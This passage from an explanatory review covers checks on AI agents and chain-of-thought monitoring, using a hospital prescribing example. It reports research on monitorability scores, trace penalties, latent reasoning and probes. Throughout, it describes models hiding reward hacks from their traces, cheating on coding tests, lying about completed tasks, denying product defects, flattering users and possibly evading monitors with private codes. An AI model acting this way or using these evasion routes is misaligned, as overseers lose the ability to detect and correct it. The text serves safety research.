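Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe. They cite good results for several rule-based systems. For example, AgentSpec prevented unsafe behaviour in over 90% of tests on coding agents, and Agent-C perfectly enforced its rules about the order of actions on retail and airline tasks. But these systems check a plan against policies before some relevant facts are available.

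In the hospital, Cedar can check an order against Ana's record before anyone goes to her bed. A nurse or a sensor has to check at the bedside that the patient is Ana, and an infusion pump's speed can be checked only once the pump starts. Bensalem and colleagues propose a separate check at each stage. If each succeeds 99% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, all three succeed about 97% of the time ($0.99^3$). They concede that one component could contain all three stages, so their argument is about when to check rather than how many programs to use. They also leave open how to estimate these probabilities from an agent's behaviour, where successive steps are not independent.

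These checks would not show why the assistant chose an action, even with perfect data at every stage. If two painkillers are permitted for Ana and the assistant picks the stronger one because of the consultant's remark, Cedar allows the order. A gateway also cannot detect when the assistant fails to request a drug that Ana needs, because there is no tool call to check.

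## Reasoning in ordinary language read by monitors

A gateway that checks tool calls can't show why the assistant chose the stronger painkiller for Ana, but the assistant's reasoning trace might include the consultant's remark. AI companies therefore usually let a model reason in ordinary language and have a second model, the monitor, review its trace and actions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this arrangement as typical. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI already uses such monitoring to find misbehaviour in its newest models and in agents that work inside the company.

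### Monitorability and faithfulness

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour, such as whether a consultant's remark influenced an order. It depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a monitor that can't read French can't use a reasoning trace written in French, even if the trace is faithful.

Guan and colleagues explain why OpenAI measures monitorability instead of faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its trace is not completely faithful, but a monitor able to fill in the missing step can still follow it. Complete faithfulness is also very hard to measure, because nobody has a full record of what determined the answer. But if an unfaithful trace omits the consultant's remark, even an excellent monitor may have nothing to find.

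A simpler method is to rate the traces themselves. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge whether a person could follow a trace and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. These ratings describe how models write by default, and Emmons and colleagues recommend separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

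### How OpenAI scores monitors

In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a set of 13 evaluations with 24 environments. Each evaluation needs some way to establish what the model did without relying on its trace. They used three:

- **Intervention:** The researchers change one thing in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. In one evaluation, a model diagnoses patients from real case data, with or without the patient's own opinion. The monitor has to detect whether the opinion influenced the diagnosis.
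- **Process:** The model solves a mathematics or physics problem for which experts have listed the possible methods. If the answer is right, the monitor should find one of those methods in the trace.
- **Outcome:** The result itself reveals the behaviour. If a model passes the tests on an impossible coding task, it must have cheated.

The score is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the orders influenced by a remark and clears 95% of the rest scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25. If only one order in 100 is influenced, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate but scores 0.

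Interventions need a more lenient version of this score. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time by chance, and 85% of the time when the prompt hints at D. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the D answers. A monitor that flags 71% of the D answers therefore gets full marks for detection. But if the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, the hint accounts for 94% of the D answers. The monitor could then miss a quarter of the answers caused by the hint and still get full marks.

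Chance also affected the early results. When an intervention has no real effect, about half of the small samples will still seem to show one. This made the score on one evaluation appear to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues now use some samples to select the cases with a real effect and others to score the monitor.

### What the trace adds

Monitors that read the trace did far better than monitors that saw only tool calls and final answers, even when they saw nothing else, though they generally did best when they saw everything. Longer traces were easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that giving monitors more time to reason helped them more if they could read the trace.

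Two weaknesses matter for the hospital. Monitoring scores were very low on an evaluation of whether models agree with users to please them, and monitors missed some cases where a model lied about completing a task after its tools failed. Guan and colleagues suggest that such a lie is too simple to require written reasoning. The same may be true of deferring to a consultant.

Asking the model a follow-up question can help the monitor. After the model answered, the researchers asked something like "Did you do something sketchy?" and let the monitor read the reasoning that followed. This improved detection more than letting the monitor read only the model's reply to the question, which suggests that the models were less open in their replies than in their reasoning.

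All the monitors were OpenAI models, so traces from other OpenAI models may have been easier for them to interpret than traces from competitors' models. The evaluations may also be unrealistic, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

### The monitorability tax and the format cost

A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI tested how this affects monitoring by pretraining a family of models with compute that varied by a factor of about 100, then training them all to reason on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and its written reasoning was easier to monitor.

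If the small model has a quarter as many parameters as the large one but writes eight times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy, it needs roughly twice the computation. If the hospital used that extra computation to let the large model reason for longer, it would get slightly better answers, but the traces would be harder to monitor. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra computation and the small loss of capability that come with choosing the small model.

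Requiring a set format, by contrast, lowers accuracy, but Lee and colleagues recovered much of the loss by converting answers written without the format afterwards, which took about twice as many tokens. The hospital could therefore adopt either approach mainly by using more computation.

The benefits are harder to compare. If the hospital requires one line per prescription, a program can catch every skipped drug but can't detect a consultant's influence. With a smaller model that writes a longer trace, a monitor is more likely to notice both problems but could still miss either one.

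Accepting the tax is also not always an option. If the hospital needs the best answers that the largest model can give after long reasoning, a smaller model may not be able to match them. OpenAI's comparison also left out the extra time that longer traces take. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

### An accidental penalty on a trace

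Developers might try to improve traces by penalising signs of misbehaviour in them. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that did this by accident. A penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut the developers did not want) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces. Yet features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 at the start there would be:

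| | Mentioned in the trace | Not mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of training | 888 | 112 |
| End of training | 801 | 459 |

Hacks that a trace monitor could not catch would have roughly quadrupled, although anyone who judged the run by the words in the traces would have thought it had greatly reduced the problem.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. However, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on the trace, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write while reasoning. OpenAI also aims to avoid strong direct pressure on traces.

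Narrow pressure may do less damage. When Guan and colleagues penalised mentions of three specific topics, monitorability fell in only one of their 13 evaluations. They suspect the effect was small because the topics seldom came up during training.

### Whether a required format has the same effect

Google's penalty depended on what the model disclosed in its trace. Under such a penalty, an assistant loses reward for writing "I will clear this because the consultant is happy" and can avoid the loss by leaving the sentence out. A rule that requires one line per prescription doesn't create this incentive, because mentioning the consultant doesn't affect whether the trace passes.

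Restricting the form of a model's reasoning can also remove content from it. If the format only lets the model list drugs and evaluate rules, the model has nowhere to write that the consultant's remark influenced it, even though the remark can still affect the verdict. The people in Doyle and Patil's examples built workarounds, but the model may just leave the remark out. The hospital could add a free-text field for other considerations, as long as nothing in that field ever lowered the model's reward.

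Length limits are another rule about form. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested a reward for brevity in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach right answers in fewer tokens, without penalising any topic. A language model then rated the traces for clarity and completeness from 0 to 4, and the average rating on a set of difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. This modest loss shows that a rule can make traces less informative even if it isn't about their content.

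A model must also be able to control its own reasoning to follow a format. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on rules such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words while reasoning, and compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. This makes it harder to impose a reasoning format through a prompt, but OpenAI finds it reassuring because a model that can't avoid a word on request probably can't reliably keep a bad motive out of its trace either.

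Training a model to follow a format might therefore also teach it some of the control it would need to evade a monitor. Constrained decoding avoids this problem because the model doesn't need that skill, but it can lower accuracy. The hospital could measure the format's effect on monitoring by adding a consultant's remark to some test cases and comparing how often a monitor detects the remark's influence with and without the format. Structured audits can't measure this effect because they test only whether the required steps are present.

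### Training traces to be informative

Anwar and colleagues looked for a way to make traces more useful to monitors without training on a monitor's verdicts. Their method rewards a trace for giving information about the output beyond what the prompt gives. They measure this information as the conditional mutual information $I(O;Z\mid X)$, where $X$ is the prompt, $Z$ the trace and $O$ the output.

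To estimate it, they have the model respond to the same prompt $n$ times. The reward for response $i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to an output and $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose the assistant writes four traces about Ana, and the first ends in "stop the order". The model gives that output a probability of 0.9 after the first trace, and 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.5, so the bracket equals log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If all four traces were vague and left the probability at 0.5, it would be zero.

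A model could earn this reward with a private code, such as writing "blue" whenever it was going to stop an order. To discourage this, the method limits how far training can change which outputs follow a given trace. It also focuses on the least informative traces, because the average could be high even if a few traces were useless.

The researchers tried the method on three models whose traces other training had made less informative. For GPT-OSS-120B, it recovered 56% of the rating lost to brevity on the science questions and kept 80% of the savings in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%. The second was a coding model that had learned to pass visible tests with programs that failed hidden ones, and seldom mentioned this in its traces:

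| | Before | After the method | After a reward for longer traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Correct programs | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Cheating that the monitor flags | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Average trace length in tokens | 53 | 237 | 233 |

Out of 1,000 programs, the number that cheated without being flagged fell from about 851 to 167. Most of this drop came from the model cheating less, since only about 262 would have escaped even if the monitor had still flagged just 1.4% of cheating programs. Trace length alone doesn't explain the gain in detection. But the hospital would have to pay for traces more than four times as long, and the monitor would still miss over 60% of the remaining cases.

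The third model had learned to deny a product's defects to customers. After the training, it denied them in 24.5% of the relevant conversations, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those denials, up from 39.5%.

The method also helped with models whose traces had not been degraded. On one set of harmful requests, it made a monitor better at predicting unsafe responses and shortened the traces by about a tenth, so it doesn't always require more tokens.

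The evidence on faithfulness is more mixed. Anwar and colleagues cut traces short to measure how much they influenced the output. This influence increased for the coding and customer-service models, but not on the safety tests. It is also unknown whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion. Applying the method to agents would take a lot of compute, because it has to generate and score several alternatives for each prompt.

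### Reasoning that never becomes text

A model can also reason without writing words, by feeding lists of numbers from its last layer back into itself. This latent reasoning takes fewer steps but leaves no text for a monitor to read. The monitor can instead use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared written and latent reasoning in versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Some prompts included the right answer as a hint, and monitors had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The table gives the probability that a monitor ranks a random case where the hint changed the answer above a random case where it did not, so 0.5 is chance. The test questions came from different collections than the training questions.

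| How the model reasons | Mathematics, text monitor | Mathematics, probe | Social questions, text monitor | Social questions, probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In writing | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Latent, CODI method | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Latent, SIM-CoT method | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| No intermediate reasoning | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The task and the monitor's access to activations mattered more than whether the model wrote its reasoning. Written reasoning helped in mathematics because a model that followed a hint often contradicted its own work. In the training domain, the answer disagreed with the last calculation in 79% of hint-following cases, compared with 4% of other cases. On questions about everyday knowledge, models could easily write plausible support for whichever answer the hint suggested. An order for Ana may be more like an everyday question,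 since a model can find a plausible medical reason for either painkiller.

In the last row, monitors did well even with no reasoning to read, which is a reason for caution. The hint was always correct, which probably made a right answer from a weak model suspicious. The study also covered only one small base model and one kind of hint, which the researchers had trained the models to follow.

Another disadvantage of probes is the need for labelled examples, such as the examples of hint-following that Ferreira and colleagues used to train theirs. A monitor that reads English can detect a problem that nobody has labelled in advance. A hospital could build a probe for deference to consultants, but only if it had already thought of that risk.

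Latent reasoning has spread beyond small research models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly makes limited use of repeated layers, a related technique that adds computation but no text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who fears that developers will expand the technique until models do almost all their reasoning where monitors cannot read it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that preserving trace monitoring is a core goal of the company's research.

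### Broad coverage without a guarantee

A monitor's main advantage over a certificate checker is that nobody has to write a complete specification first. A monitor reading Ana's trace could detect that the model had guessed a dose, misunderstood a note or deferred to a consultant, even if no rule mentioned any of these. The model also loses little or no accuracy, because it reasons as it would have anyway.

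However, the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the model behaved well. The trace may have left out the problem, or the monitor may have misread it. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. The hospital can reduce the risk by combining monitors with checks on actions, but it can't calculate from test scores how often an untested kind of misbehaviour would go undetected.

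Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called monitoring promising but warned that it might be fragile. The evidence at the end of 2025 was fairly encouraging. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady.

Later evidence is less favourable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without a trace, as do models with some newer architectures. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI regards its measures of both abilities as imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report, based on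 AISI's tests of unreleased models, that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they expected. A hospital that depended on monitors would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever it replaced the assistant's model, and might have to keep an older model if the new one failed.
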